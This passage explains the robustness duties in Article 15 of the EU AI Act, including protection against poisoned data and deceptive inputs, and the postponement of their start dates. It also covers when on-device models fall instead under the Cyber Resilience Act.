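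Article 15 of the AI Act, which applies only to high-risk AI systems, requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their providers must also take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and deceptive inputs. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as some kinds of biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

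Many on-device models fall outside Article 15. A spam filter is not normally high-risk, and the AI Act's high-risk list excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, which probably covers most liveness checks in banking apps. For these models, the Cyber Resilience Act is the more important law. Neither law prescribes signatures, hash trees or any other method. Both target outsiders who tamper with a product, and because the Cyber Resilience Act refers to the user's authorisation, it is hard to read that duty as a requirement to lock owners out.
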